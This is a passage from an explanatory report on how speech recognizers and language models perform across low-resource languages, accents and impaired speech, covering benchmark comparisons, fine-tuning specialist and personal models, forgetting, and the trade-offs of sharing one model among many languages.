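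Meta also used two of the benchmark's six collections, FLEURS and Common Voice, to evaluate Omnilingual, so some of its lead may come from familiarity with the material. Larger versions run more slowly. On the same processor, the direct 300-million-weight model transcribed speech at 639 times real time, while the 7-billion-weight model with a language model ran at 7.5 times.

Omnilingual covers 1,600 languages, but that did not ensure good results for accents within English. Metzger and colleagues found that its largest model made 15.4 more errors per 100 words than Canary-Qwen on unscripted Korean-accented English, and 5.7 more than Google's Chirp 3 on Irish English.

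### Frontier language models in low-resource languages

The performance gap between English and low-resource languages is closing among the strongest commercial language models. The size of the remaining gap depends on whether a test requires the model to write in the language or only to understand it.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), the broadest comparison of successive releases, had 53 models released between May 2024 and June 2026 translate English sentences into each of 29 languages and back. Three language models graded how much of the meaning survived, and the paper reports the grades on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 50 hardest sentences, the average rose over the period from 0.33 to 0.51 for low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 for high-resource languages, so the gap shrank from 0.49 to 0.34. The best recent models reached about 0.74 in the low-resource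 languages.

On the original scale, 0.33 is a little above the grade for a translation that omits or gets wrong a substantial part of the meaning. A score of 0.51 means the core meaning is preserved but something important has changed, and 0.74 means most of the meaning is intact, with a minor loss of detail. The best models are therefore now useful for low-resource translation, but the average model is still risky for anything important.

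Scores for high-resource languages had little room to rise, which exaggerates the difference in progress, but scores for low-resource languages still improved greatly. The trend is based on models from different companies, few of them from before 2025, rather than on one model family over time. The automatic grades correlated well with those of three professional linguists (0.78), and agreement was no worse for low-resource languages. A round trip can still miss errors that cancel each other out, and it cannot distinguish a failure to write the language from a failure to read it.

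Some of the improvement may come from reasoning rather than better knowledge of the languages. Letting a model reason before answering raised its translation score in all 27 comparisons, by 0.05 on average. Newer models are more likely to have a reasoning mode, and the trend uses each model's best setting.

The remaining gap is much smaller on knowledge tests. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives each Claude model's score on a multiple-choice exam as a percentage of its English score. The first three rows below come from the October 2025 version, and the last four are figures Anthropic gave in November 2026.

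| Model | Spanish | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 94.6% | 64.7% | 46.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 96.9% | 83.9% | 64.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.0% | 89.5% | 78.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 98.5% |

The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because Anthropic used different translations of the exam in the two years. *Afri-MCQA* (2026), an academic paper, suggests a similar starting level. It reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, scored 94% in English and 83.5% in African languages on a comparable exam.

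Model choice also matters more to speakers of low-resource languages. Using Haiku 5.5, the smallest model in the current range, instead of Fable 5.2 lowers the relative score by 1.7 points in Spanish and 11.5 in Yoruba. An application that switches to a smaller model to save money may become noticeably worse for Yoruba speakers while hardly changing for Spanish speakers.

A near-perfect relative score on such an exam does not mean that a model writes Yoruba as well as English, because a multiple-choice exam never requires it to write a sentence in Yoruba. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* compared six versions of open models and found a correlation of 0.83 between their scores on a multilingual knowledge test and their scores on an English one. Most of the mistakes came from missing facts, not misread questions, and the models nearly always reasoned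 in English whatever the language of the question. The knowledge scores had a weak negative correlation (−0.26) with users' ratings of the models' answers, while round-trip translation scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those ratings. The exact correlations deserve little weight because the study covered only six versions and the user ratings came from seven well-resourced languages.

Judging whether a sentence is correct is harder still. Burkert and colleagues had linguists write sentences whose correctness depends on rules absent from English, and kept those that misled the models most. Of the 53 models, 29 did no better than chance on these sentences, and on average the models accepted more than half of the faulty ones. Strong models did well on ordinary errors. Someone relying on an assistant to check a formal letter in their language could therefore get help with common mistakes but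 little warning of subtler ones.

### Uneven progress between models

A high score in English does not guarantee a small gap between English and other languages. Of the five models that da Silva and Eicher tested on articles in different languages, Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest in English but had the largest average drop in the others. New releases can bring large gains. RWS's *Understand how today's LLMs perform across multiple tasks and languages* reports scores above 4.5 out of 5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on several tasks in Kinyarwanda, a language in which earlier models could barely write coherent text. But RWS also warns in *AI's language gap is closing* (2026) that performance can shift unpredictably from one generation to the next. The company sells language services, including evaluation, and employs the researchers behind M-GATE, so it has a commercial interest in both claims. Still,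 its warning agrees with what Metzger and colleagues found for accents.

Open-weight models have gained less. On medical questions in *HealMed* (2026), the best of them, Qwen3-32B-thinking, scored 21.7 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in six better-resourced languages. Commercial models were more accurate and more consistent across languages. Specialist medical training alone did not make a model more consistent.

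*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found an even wider divide in basic linguistic ability. Google's open Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 both scored about 99% in the best-resourced languages. In the languages with the least data, every model family, including the newer Gemma 4, scored between 60% and 69%, where guessing would give 50%. The further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant also lowered scores, most of all in low-resource languages, so a community adapting an open model may do better starting from the raw version.

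The effects of model size and data are harder to separate in language models than in the Omnilingual comparison, because companies change both at once. Data nevertheless explain much of the difference between languages. Burkert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between a language's average translation score and the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Fijian, with about 0.0001% of the archive, scored 0.29, while Maltese scored 0.74 despite also having one of the smallest shares of the languages tested. They suggest that Maltese scores higher because, as an official language of the European Union, it has carefully translated texts and steady institutional support.

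## Specialist models for one group or one language

An improved general model still works badly for some people, such as the speakers with severe disorders in Google's experiment. To serve one group better, a developer can build a specialist model for it instead of using the same weights for everyone.

The usual method is to fine-tune a public general model. The developer first makes sure that the model can write the language at all, which can take real work. Zolkepli (2026), in *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, had to add 746 characters to NVIDIA's Parakeet recognizer before training it on 50 new languages. The developer then trains the model on the group's data in small steps, tests it on held-out examples after each pass through the data (an epoch), and keeps the version that did best.

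### What a specialist loses

Models tend to lose some of their other abilities during this training because nothing in it encourages them to keep those abilities. Researchers call this forgetting. After fine-tuning 20 recognizers on the 50 languages, Zolkepli tested them again on English, Spanish, French and German. In the median model, the character error rate (CER) on these four languages rose by 5.7 percentage points. All 20 models got worse, with increases ranging from 0.4 points, within the margin of error, for a model with 32 billion weights to 46.4 points for a much smaller one from the same family.

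Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights, does not reliably prevent this. It cut the loss from 9.4 points to 4.3 in Qwen3-ASR 0.6B and from 2.5 to 1.8 in Meta's MMS, but raised it from 3.4 to 4.3 in Whisper large-v3. However, LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so a provider can switch off the added ones whenever someone speaks English.

That does not work for people who mix languages in one sentence. Zolkepli also tested the models on synthetic recordings of Gujarati, Burmese and Tajik with English words mixed in. The median model wrote 12% of the English words in English before fine-tuning and 1% afterward. It dropped the rest or spelled them in the other language's script.

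A specialist model can also become too narrow within its own language. When Zolkepli trained the smallest Whisper model on Malaysian call-centre recordings, its error rate on held-out calls fell from 39.7% to 30.9% between the second and tenth epochs. Over the same period, its error rate on a public Malay benchmark with 12 kinds of speech rose from 28.4% to 36.6%, which testing on calls alone would not have revealed.

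### Two challenges on impaired speech

For dysarthric speech, the largest public tests of specialist models are two competitions organized by the Speech Accessibility Project. The 2025 challenge, which Zheng and colleagues describe, used about 415 hours of recordings from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke. Teams trained their models on recordings from 369 of these speakers, and the organizers based the final ranking on recordings from 50 others. They removed every test recording whose sentence appeared in the training data.

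The best of 22 teams reached a word error rate (WER) of 8.11%, compared with 17.82% for Whisper large-v2 without fine-tuning. That team fine-tuned a version of Parakeet with 1.1 billion weights, cut long recordings into sentences, and averaged the weights of several copies saved during training. Ten teams failed to beat untuned Whisper, so access to the recordings did not guarantee a good specialist model.

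The 8.11% mostly reflects results for people with Parkinson's disease, who supplied about three quarters of the speech in both training and testing. The winning system's error rate varied widely among them, averaging 9.6% across speakers with a standard deviation of 14 points. For speakers with ALS, it averaged 5.1% with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Fine-tuning helped the ALS speakers more even though they supplied much less of the data, possibly because those in the test varied less.

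*Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) describes an entry to the second challenge. The team started from the same Parakeet model and had about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 speakers. Their best entry had a CER of 7.81% on the first hidden test set, compared with 15.26% for the organizers' baseline. Its WER was 11.69%, higher than the 2025 winner's, but the speakers were probably harder to recognize. Only 13 of the 193 people in the hidden test sets had Parkinson's, while 58 had cerebral palsy, and error rates for speakers with cerebral palsy were much higher in the team's own tests. Similar models transcribed live speech on ordinary processors with a delay of about 0.9 seconds and a CER of about 8%.

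To find out who benefited, Nguyen and colleagues took 124 speakers who were not in their model's training data and grouped them by how badly Whisper transcribed their speech. The groups therefore reflect how hard the speech is for a machine to transcribe, not a clinical rating. They then compared Parakeet's performance before and after a single round of fine-tuning. Using Whisper for the comparison as well would have let speakers whom it happened to transcribe unusually badly distort the result. The table covers only sentences that were not in the training data.

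| Whisper's CER for the speaker | Speakers | Parakeet's CER before | Parakeet's CER after | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5–15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15–30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

Fine-tuning helped the most severely affected speakers most, yet they still had sixteen times the error rate of the mildest group. Almost a third of the characters in their transcripts were wrong, so a dictated message would need heavy correction. Nguyen and colleagues also found that several changes to their system made no difference on average but worsened results for slow or severely affected speakers. They recommend checking results separately for the speakers who are hardest to recognize.

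Across all 124 speakers, fine-tuning removed 35% of errors on new sentences, close to the 33% that Google removed by adding disordered speech to its general training. The two studies used different speakers, recognizers and error measures, so their results can't be used to rank the methods, but they give no sign that a separate model is much more accurate. The advantage of a separate model is that any team with access to the project's recordings can build one by fine-tuning a public model, whereas Google's method requires the company's own data and computers.

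### Familiar sentences and familiar speakers

Participants in the Speech Accessibility Project often read the same prompts, so a test recording may contain a sentence the model has already learned from another speaker. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much this matters by holding back some recordings from 300 training speakers and comparing them with recordings from the 124 new speakers. The table gives the fine-tuned model's CER, with the original Parakeet's in brackets.

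| | Sentence in training data | New sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker in training data | 1.45% (13.87%) | 5.02% (9.32%) |
| New speaker | 2.58% (16.18%) | 6.42% (9.89%) |

The error rate for new speakers was 3.8 points lower on familiar sentences than on new ones, while the error rate on new sentences was only 1.4 points lower for familiar speakers than for new ones. The original Parakeet did worse on the familiar sentences than on the new ones, so the familiar sentences were not easier in themselves.

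These comparisons show only an association, because the groups also differ in speakers, prompt types and recording length. Many of the repeated prompts are short commands. When Nguyen and colleagues compared recordings of similar length, new sentences had 1.7 times as many errors as familiar ones, down from 2.5 times. The benefit of a familiar speaker may be smaller than it looks, since the held-back recordings came from the same sessions as the training recordings.

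A test that reuses training sentences can therefore understate the errors a recognizer will make when people dictate their own words. In the most severe group, the CER over all recordings, most of them of familiar sentences, fell from 56.4% to 16.4%. On new sentences it was 30.6%, almost twice as high. The 2025 challenge and Google's experiment avoided this problem by keeping training sentences out of the test. Results on familiar sentences are still useful for people who mainly give a device a fixed set of commands. The lowest error rate, 0.75%, was for sentences that the same person had already recorded for training.

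### Why languages compete within one model

When added languages take up so much of a model's capacity that the others get worse, researchers call it the curse of multilinguality. It is a form of negative transfer, but it can affect even languages with plenty of data. The main attempt to measure it is *ATLAS*, whose 774 training runs covered models of up to 8 billion weights. The researchers fitted this formula for a model's loss in one language:

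L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β.

Here K is the number of languages, N the number of weights and D the amount of training text per language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The researchers estimated φ at 0.11, so the second term, the loss from limited model capacity, grows as languages are added. They estimated ψ at −0.04, so the third term shrinks slightly as languages are added, because training on one language helps with others.

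According to the formula, a developer who wants to cover four times as many languages without reducing performance in any of them needs 1.4 times the weights and 2.74 times the total text. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so it rises about 3.8-fold. Training four separate models would take four times the computing, so sharing one model saves very little during training. The gain comes afterward, when the developer stores and maintains one somewhat larger model instead of four.

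Other experiments give conflicting results on how serious the curse is. In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), which studies models that rewrite informal spellings in standard form, languages did best on average in mixtures of only two or three. Adding training data did not remove the decline in larger mixtures. But *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* found no significant curse in models with 3 billion weights. English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages, though English made up 40% of the training text throughout. Giving rare languages a larger share of the rest raised English loss slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707. With a guaranteed 40% share, English is at much less risk from added languages than Fon is.

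In theory, the decline may be avoidable. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space a model uses to represent meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. In real models, the researchers still observed a decline, which depended on the data, the computing used and the evaluation method.

### Fifty languages, together and alone

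Zolkepli's November 2026 study is the most direct test of whether a low-resource language needs its own recognizer. It covers 50 low-resource languages in 11 writing systems, including Fon. Zolkepli first tested 28 public multilingual recognizers unchanged, then fine-tuned 24 models on all 50 languages together. Each language had at most 1,000 clips, or about 98 minutes of speech on average. The test set had 25 clips per language, and the main score is the CER averaged over languages, so each language counts equally.

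Every model improved, by 16.6 to 53.1 points. The best, a version of Meta's Omnilingual with 7 billion weights, reached 9.5%. In a typical Fon clip, the original Whisper large-v3 ran words together, writing "bono sodo ak bume" for "bo no so do akpo me". The fine-tuned version transcribed that phrase correctly, though it still got 17.8% of the characters in the whole clip wrong. Even with lists of likely word sequences, the lowest word error rate was 34.4%, so the transcripts still need correction.

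Nearly all of this improvement depended on what the models had learned from other languages. Zolkepli trained several of the same architectures on the same data from random weights, and they ended 60 to 77 points behind the pretrained versions. A better training recipe would probably have closed some of that gap, but 82 hours of speech is far too little to train a model from scratch. Twelve of the languages were not on any model's list of supported languages. On those twelve, every model started with a CER of 46% or worse, and the best ended at 11.7%.

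Much of what carries over is a general ability to process speech. When Zolkepli froze the part of Qwen3-ASR 0.6B that processes sound and trained only the part that writes text, the CER was 21.0%, not far from the 18.2% reached by training the whole model. Whether a model already supported a related language made little difference after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, one large recognizer had a CER of 50.7% for languages related to one it supported and 61.2% for the others, but afterward the CERs were 15.0% and 16.7%.

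The training and test clips come from the same collections, so a model could have learned the recording style instead of the language. Zolkepli could check this with independent recordings for four of the languages, and the median model kept 79% of its improvement on them.

Zolkepli then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-ASR 0.6B, which has about 0.8 billion weights in total, on each language. The separate copies beat the shared model by 2.8 points on average, and only eight languages did better in the shared model. Part of the difference arose because each copy could stop training at the epoch that suited its language. But the copies were still better when compared at the final epoch, with an error rate of 15.9% against 18.3% for the shared model.

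Here, even the seven languages with fewer than 500 clips did better alone, although the statistical model from earlier in the report would predict that languages with the least data gain most from sharing. The pretrained model had probably already supplied most of what training on other languages could add. Another of Zolkepli's experiments supports this explanation. With at least 100 clips per language, models first trained on forty of the languages learned the remaining ten no better than models without that training. With only 25 clips per language, the earlier training usually made results slightly worse.

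The advantage of separate training did not hold in every version of the experiment.

| Model | What Zolkepli trained | CER, fewer languages | CER, all fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | All weights, one language at a time | 15.4% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | All weights, 11 languages together | 16.9% | 19.5% |
| Whisper small | All weights, 10 languages together | 17.3% | 17.9% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | All weights, 10 languages together | 13.1% | 15.4% |
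| MMS | A very small added set of weights, one language at a time | 16.8% | 14.0% |

In each row, both figures are for the same languages. The last row shows the opposite result from the others. When Zolkepli froze MMS and trained new weights numbering about 0.3% of the model's own, one set shared by all fifty languages beat a separate set for each. Competition for capacity cannot explain this, because sharing left far fewer weights per language. Perhaps a tiny set of weights needs varied data to learn anything useful, but the experiment does not test this.

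### Whether larger models would change the result

Zolkepli suggests that a recognizer this small may have too little capacity for each of the fifty languages that share it. If so, a larger model should lose less by sharing. *ATLAS* supports this for text. Its multilingual models did worse than one-language models of the same size, but the gap shrank as both grew. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026), which studies models that read text as images, found that a larger multilingual model recovered everything that smaller ones had lost by adding languages. It also beat a smaller English-only model on English. But a larger English-only model might have improved as well, so this comparison does not show that sharing stops hurting performance.

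The speech results fit the capacity explanation less well. Training on ten languages instead of fifty helped Whisper large-v3-turbo by 2.3 points and Whisper small by only 0.6, although the first model has more than three times the weights. Both models are small, and ten languages are few, so this is weak evidence against that explanation. Nobody in these studies trained a recognizer with several billion weights on each language alone, which would settle the matter. Larger models probably narrow the gap, but it is too early to say that they reverse it.

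For a community choosing a speech recognizer now, the starting model matters more than whether each language gets its own copy. The Omnilingual model with 7 billion weights, shared by all fifty languages, had a character error rate (CER) of 9.5%, compared with 15.4% for the separate copies of Qwen3-ASR. Fifty separate copies of a model also take fifty times the storage of one shared copy. More recordings help too. Training the shared Qwen model on 1,000 clips per language for three epochs, instead of 100 clips for 24 epochs, lowered its CER by 9.7 points, although it processed about the same number of clips in total.

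### Text models and their vocabularies

A language model's tokenizer splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. If developers build that vocabulary mostly from other languages, the tokenizer splits a language's words into many small pieces, which the model must combine to interpret each word. A specialist model can have a vocabulary built for its own language.

Kianimoghadam Jouneghani (2026), in *MKJ at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, compared specialist and general models in a competition to detect polarizing social media posts in 22 languages. Kianimoghadam Jouneghani started with XLM-RoBERTa, a general model, for every language, tested 4 to 13 alternatives for each, and normally switched only if one improved the score on development data by at least two points out of 100. The final system used a specialist for nine languages, a different general model for four, and a combination of models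 for the other nine. Most of the combinations averaged the predictions of a specialist and a general model, much like the blend of personal and population data in the toy model.

The largest gains from a specialist model on development data were 10.6 points in Odia and 8.1 in Khmer, which each have their own script. Kianimoghadam Jouneghani attributes such gains partly to better tokenizers. In Bengali, XLM-RoBERTa split words into an average of 1.84 fragments, and the specialist into 1.14. But the figures for individual languages do not show a simple relationship between tokenization and gains.

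| Language | Reduction in fragments per word | Improvement on development data |
|---|---|---|
| German | 8.8% | 7.0 points |
| Arabic | 25.9% | 3.0 points |
| Bengali | 38.0% | 0.7 points |

These are the only three languages for which the paper gives both figures and the final system used a specialist alone. The three cases show that counting fragments is a poor way to choose a model, but they do not show that tokenizers are unimportant, because the specialists also differ from XLM-RoBERTa in training data and design.

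A specialist's training text matters too. In Burmese and Nepali, specialists trained on formal writing did worse on social media posts than a strong general model. Development sets of about 160 posts also made choosing a model unreliable. The German specialist finished 5.1 points behind the best competitor on the test set, despite its large gain on the development set. The Khmer specialist labeled about 95% of test posts as polarizing, so it had learned little about non-polarizing posts.

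*ATLAS* gives better evidence that shared vocabulary matters. When the researchers trained models on pairs of languages, languages with the same script interfered with each other less than languages with different scripts. They attribute this to the fragments that languages with the same script can share. The pixel models have no fragments to share, and adding languages with a familiar script hurt their performance as much as adding languages with new scripts.

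### Data that only a language's own speakers can check

*Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Philippy, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that large commercial models are still noticeably less fluent in Luxembourgish than in neighboring languages and often confuse it with German. Yet Luxembourgish should be one of the easiest low-resource languages for a general model. It is close to German, has many French loanwords, uses the Latin alphabet, has government support, and has more online text than many languages with far more speakers.

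One reason is that much of the available data is bad. Developers collect sentence pairs in two languages by searching the web automatically. Philippy and colleagues checked four public collections of English–Luxembourgish pairs and found that the supposedly Luxembourgish half was not in Luxembourgish in 0.8% of pairs in WikiMatrix, 21% in NLLB, 70% in KDE4 and 99% in CCMatrix. A developer who cannot read Luxembourgish might train a model on CCMatrix, get poor results and wrongly conclude that the language is hard to learn.

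Some of the same researchers had built a better collection from a Luxembourg news publisher whose articles appear in three languages on separate websites. Standard tools could not match the articles, so the researchers compared only those published within three days of each other, then looked for matching sentences in each pair. They had to know how the publisher worked, which they could not have learned from a general-purpose search.

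Even with good local data, models still benefited from other languages. When the researchers gave models examples of tasks to imitate, instructions in English, French or German with answers in Luxembourgish worked better than examples entirely in Luxembourgish. The models followed instructions more reliably in languages they knew well. Philippy and colleagues conclude that local data and transfer from other languages depend on each other. They also argue that languages with fewer advantages than Luxembourgish will face worse problems, which is plausible but does not strictly follow from one case.

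Where human-written data is scarce, a larger model can generate training data. In *Kakugo*, Devine, Sanni and colleagues (2026) made small specialist language models for 54 languages for less than $50 each. For each language, the open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote questions and answers and translated existing English conversations. The researchers then fine-tuned IBM's Granite 4 Micro, which has about 3 billion weights, on this data. On average, the specialists scored 9.9 points higher than the original Granite in reading comprehension and 8.8 points higher in sorting texts by topic, but only 1.9 points higher in general knowledge.

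The gains were largest where Granite had been weakest. On a 100-point measure of translation from English, the Maori score rose from 11.3 to 36.7. In Telugu, which Granite already handled fairly well, the specialist beat it on only one of five tests. The larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, did poorly on low-resource languages in the round-trip translation test described earlier, so some of its errors and foreign phrasing probably pass into the specialists. Devine and colleagues say the method would fail for a language the larger model cannot handle, and Fon is not among their 54 languages.

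### General models as the starting point

Most of these specialists began as general models. The leading entries in the 2025 speech challenge all started from Parakeet or Whisper, every pretrained recognizer in Zolkepli's study had learned from many languages, and the Hausa specialist in the SemEval comparison is adapted from XLM-RoBERTa. Training from scratch makes sense only for languages with a lot of text. In *ATLAS*, a 2-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on one language overtook a fine-tuned multilingual model only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Devine and colleagues had far less text, at most 77 million tokens per language.

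A model can also fall between general and specialist. In *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data* (2025), Ji, Li and colleagues continued training Meta's Llama 3 on about 500 languages, using up to 671 billion tokens. Including translated sentence pairs generally helped, especially for low-resource languages. They also found that Llama 3 and 3.1, which had already been trained on very large amounts of text, were harder to adapt than the older Llama 2. A stronger general model may therefore need more data or more careful training to adapt.

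The choice of starting model can still determine whether a specialist is useful. In Zolkepli's main comparison, 21 recognizers trained on the same 82 hours of speech had character error rates from 11.0% to 35.9%. A community that keeps its recordings can fine-tune again whenever a better general model appears, without having anyone re-record the same sentences.

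## Fine-tuning a speech recognizer to one speaker

The specialist recognizers in the last section learned from hundreds of people with impaired speech, but still got almost a third of characters wrong for the speakers who were hardest to recognize. Relatives and carers often understand such speakers well because they have had years to get used to one voice. Developers can give a recognizer a similar advantage by fine-tuning it on recordings of a single person.

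### How to make a personal model

Paulo Condado, a Portuguese researcher with cerebral palsy and dysarthria, made a recognizer for his own voice in 2026 with his colleague Fernando Lobo. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) describes the process in enough detail for others to repeat it.

Condado wrote sentences in Portuguese and read them aloud in his office, using the microphone in an ordinary webcam. Since he read from his own text, he had the correct transcript of every recording. He made 765 recordings, totaling 3 hours and 22 minutes. He and Lobo used 85% of them for training and kept the rest to check progress.

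The researchers fine-tuned Whisper large-v3, which has 1.55 billion weights, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They added the new weights to the attention layers, which determine how much each part of the input affects each part of the output. Training took up to 13 passes through the recordings, and the word error rate (WER) was usually lowest around the tenth. All training ran on one desktop computer.

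The last step was a test on 100 new sentences. Lobo wrote them without knowing what was in the training set, and Condado recorded them on a different day, so the model could not benefit from familiar sentences or from the sound of one particular session. The WER fell from 30.4% to 12.4%.

Condado now uses the model in a phone app that repeats what he says in a synthetic voice. Some errors do no harm there, since "I scream" sounds just like "ice cream" when the phone reads it aloud. But he made all the training and test recordings in a quiet office, and the model is noticeably less accurate in noisy places.

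### Google's early personal models

Google's Project Euphonia had shown years earlier that a little speech from one person could greatly improve recognition for that person. Fine-tuning in *Personalizing ASR for Dysarthric and Accented Speech with Limited Data* (Shor, Emanuel and colleagues, 2019) reduced the WER of speakers with ALS by 62%, to 10% for mild dysarthria and 20% for more serious dysarthria. Five minutes of recordings produced 76% of the improvement. *Automatic Speech Recognition of Disordered Speech* (Green, MacDonald and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to 432 people, who each recorded at least 300 short phrases. Personal models had a WER of 4.6%, compared with 31% for general models, and made fewer errors than expert human transcribers.

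Tobin and Tomanek (2021), in *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets*, then examined how many recordings a person needs. They trained models for 195 people on recording sets of different sizes and tested them on short home commands such as "Turn on the radio". Their target was a WER of 15%, at which Google Assistant carried out about 80% of commands correctly. The table shows the share of speakers who reached this target, excluding 15 people with typical speech, for whom the general model already worked.

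| Severity | Speakers | No recordings | 10 | 50 | 250 | All (median 1,788) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 69 | 45% | 78% | 93% | 96% | 99% |
| Moderate | 62 | 10% | 32% | 60% | 81% | 94% |
| Severe | 49 | 10% | 8% | 27% | 47% | 69% |

Fifty recordings, or about four minutes of speech, were enough for nearly all the mildly affected speakers. For severely affected speakers, ten recordings did not help, and even 250 were enough for fewer than half. These results may be too optimistic, because every participant had recorded more than 1,000 phrases, which probably excluded the people who find recording hardest.

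Commands are also easier to recognize than dictation. Fifteen of the participants spoke freely on a topic of their choice, and Tobin and Tomanek tested the models on that speech too. Training on 50 prompted phrases reduced errors by 34%, and training on 250 reduced them by 45%.

### Whether to tune to a group first

The statistical model described earlier suggests tuning a recognizer to similar speakers before tuning it to one person. Raja, Ganesan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*, using the eight dysarthric speakers in TORGO, the collection that Alsayegh and Masood used for their benchmark. They started from Whisper small, which has 244 million weights. The recordings totaled 132 minutes, and no test prompt appeared in the training data.

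The researchers compared four strategies: leaving Whisper untuned, tuning it on other dysarthric speakers, tuning it on the target speaker, and tuning it on the other speakers and then on the target speaker. To make a group model, they left out the target speaker, trained on six of the other seven, and used the seventh to choose which version of the model to keep. They did this with each of the seven as the speaker used for choosing, so each target speaker had seven group models to start from.

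| Speaker | Untuned | Tuned on others | Tuned on the person | Both, average start | Both, best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M03 | 7.1% | 9.8% | 6.6% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| F04 | 14.0% | 12.6% | 9.0% | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| F03 | 43.4% | 34.6% | 30.5% | 29.5% | 28.7% |
| M02 | 81.7% | 66.8% | 37.8% | 36.0% | 35.0% |
| F01 | 83.3% | 53.6% | 41.7% | 41.3% | 36.1% |
| M05 | 89.3% | 67.9% | 64.3% | 64.8% | 57.1% |
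| M01 | 99.5% | 65.4% | 43.3% | 44.3% | 37.4% |
| M04 | 149.3% | 83.8% | 59.2% | 57.1% | 50.7% |
| Average | 70.9% | 49.3% | 36.5% | 36.5% | 32.6% |

Tuning on other people's speech removed 30% of errors, and tuning on the person's own speech removed almost half. Doing both gave an average WER of 36.5% across the seven starting models, the same as personal tuning alone, with four speakers better off and four worse off. Picking the starting model with the lowest WER for each speaker lowers the figure to 32.6%, but a new user could not know in advance which model to pick, and the lowest of seven results is partly luck.

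The same problem affects the claim that starting from a group model halves the number of recordings a person must make. With 128 recordings per speaker, tuning in two steps gave a WER of 36.4%, while personal tuning alone gave 37.0% with up to 256. But an average starting model gave 36.5% even with all the recordings, so the 36.4% very probably depends on favorable starting models too.

Group tuning made recognition worse for M03, whose speech is close to typical. Whisper already recognized him well, with a WER of 7.1%. Training on more severely affected speakers raised it to 9.8%, and personal tuning afterward lowered it only to 9.1% on average. The blend formula predicts this kind of harm for someone far from the group.

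Some of the benefit for the others may have little to do with dysarthria. When Raja and colleagues tested each personal model on all eight speakers, including its own, the average error rates ranged from 49% to 62%, also well below untuned Whisper's 70.9%. Training on any TORGO speaker may help Whisper cope with the recording conditions or stop it from adding words that nobody said.

A larger experiment gives better evidence for tuning on a group first. *On-Device Personalization of Automatic Speech Recognition Models for Disordered Speech* (Tomanek, Beaufays and colleagues, 2021) describes personal models made for 100 Euphonia speakers from 50 recordings each. The median WER was 8.8% when a general model was tuned directly to the speaker, and 8.0% when it was first tuned on more than 1,000 other people with disordered speech. The group step helped much less when a speaker had many recordings.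 A group of a thousand is also far more likely than six people from TORGO to include someone who sounds like the user.

### Five speakers in five languages

Condado's recognizer is one of five that researchers described in 2026, each personalized for one speaker of a different language. Huber, Kernahan and Waibel (2026), in *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*, worked with a German speaker whose dysarthria resulted from a viral brain disease. *ASR Personalization in Pathological Voice* (Giaimis, Katkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a recognizer for an Italian woman whose diagnosis the researchers could not disclose. Muller, Tóth and Roberts (2026), in *Choosing a PEFT Variant for Per-Patient Dysarthric ASR*, studied a Hungarian man with severe dysarthria after a stroke. Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric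 and Tracheostomic Speaker*, worked with a Czech teenager who has severe dysarthria and breathes through an opening in the windpipe.

| Study | Speech used | Starting model | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues | 1.4 hours | Whisper large-v3 | 128.4% WER | 15.8% WER |
| Huber and colleagues | About 100 hours | Whisper large-v3 | 128.4% WER | 9.7% WER |
| Condado and Lobo | 3.4 hours | Whisper large-v3 | 30.4% WER | 12.4% WER |
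| Giaimis and colleagues | 22 minutes | Whisper medium | 12.2% WER | 10.4% WER |
| Muller and colleagues | 33 minutes | Whisper large-v3, first tuned on Hungarian | 49.5% WER | 27.6% WER |
| Nadrchal and colleagues | 27 hours | Whisper base | 94.4% CER | 43.3% CER |

The table shows that a recognizer can go from useless to fairly accurate with an hour or two of speech, as it did for the German speaker, and that 27 hours may not be enough for someone else. The speakers, languages and tests differ too much to rank the methods from these results.

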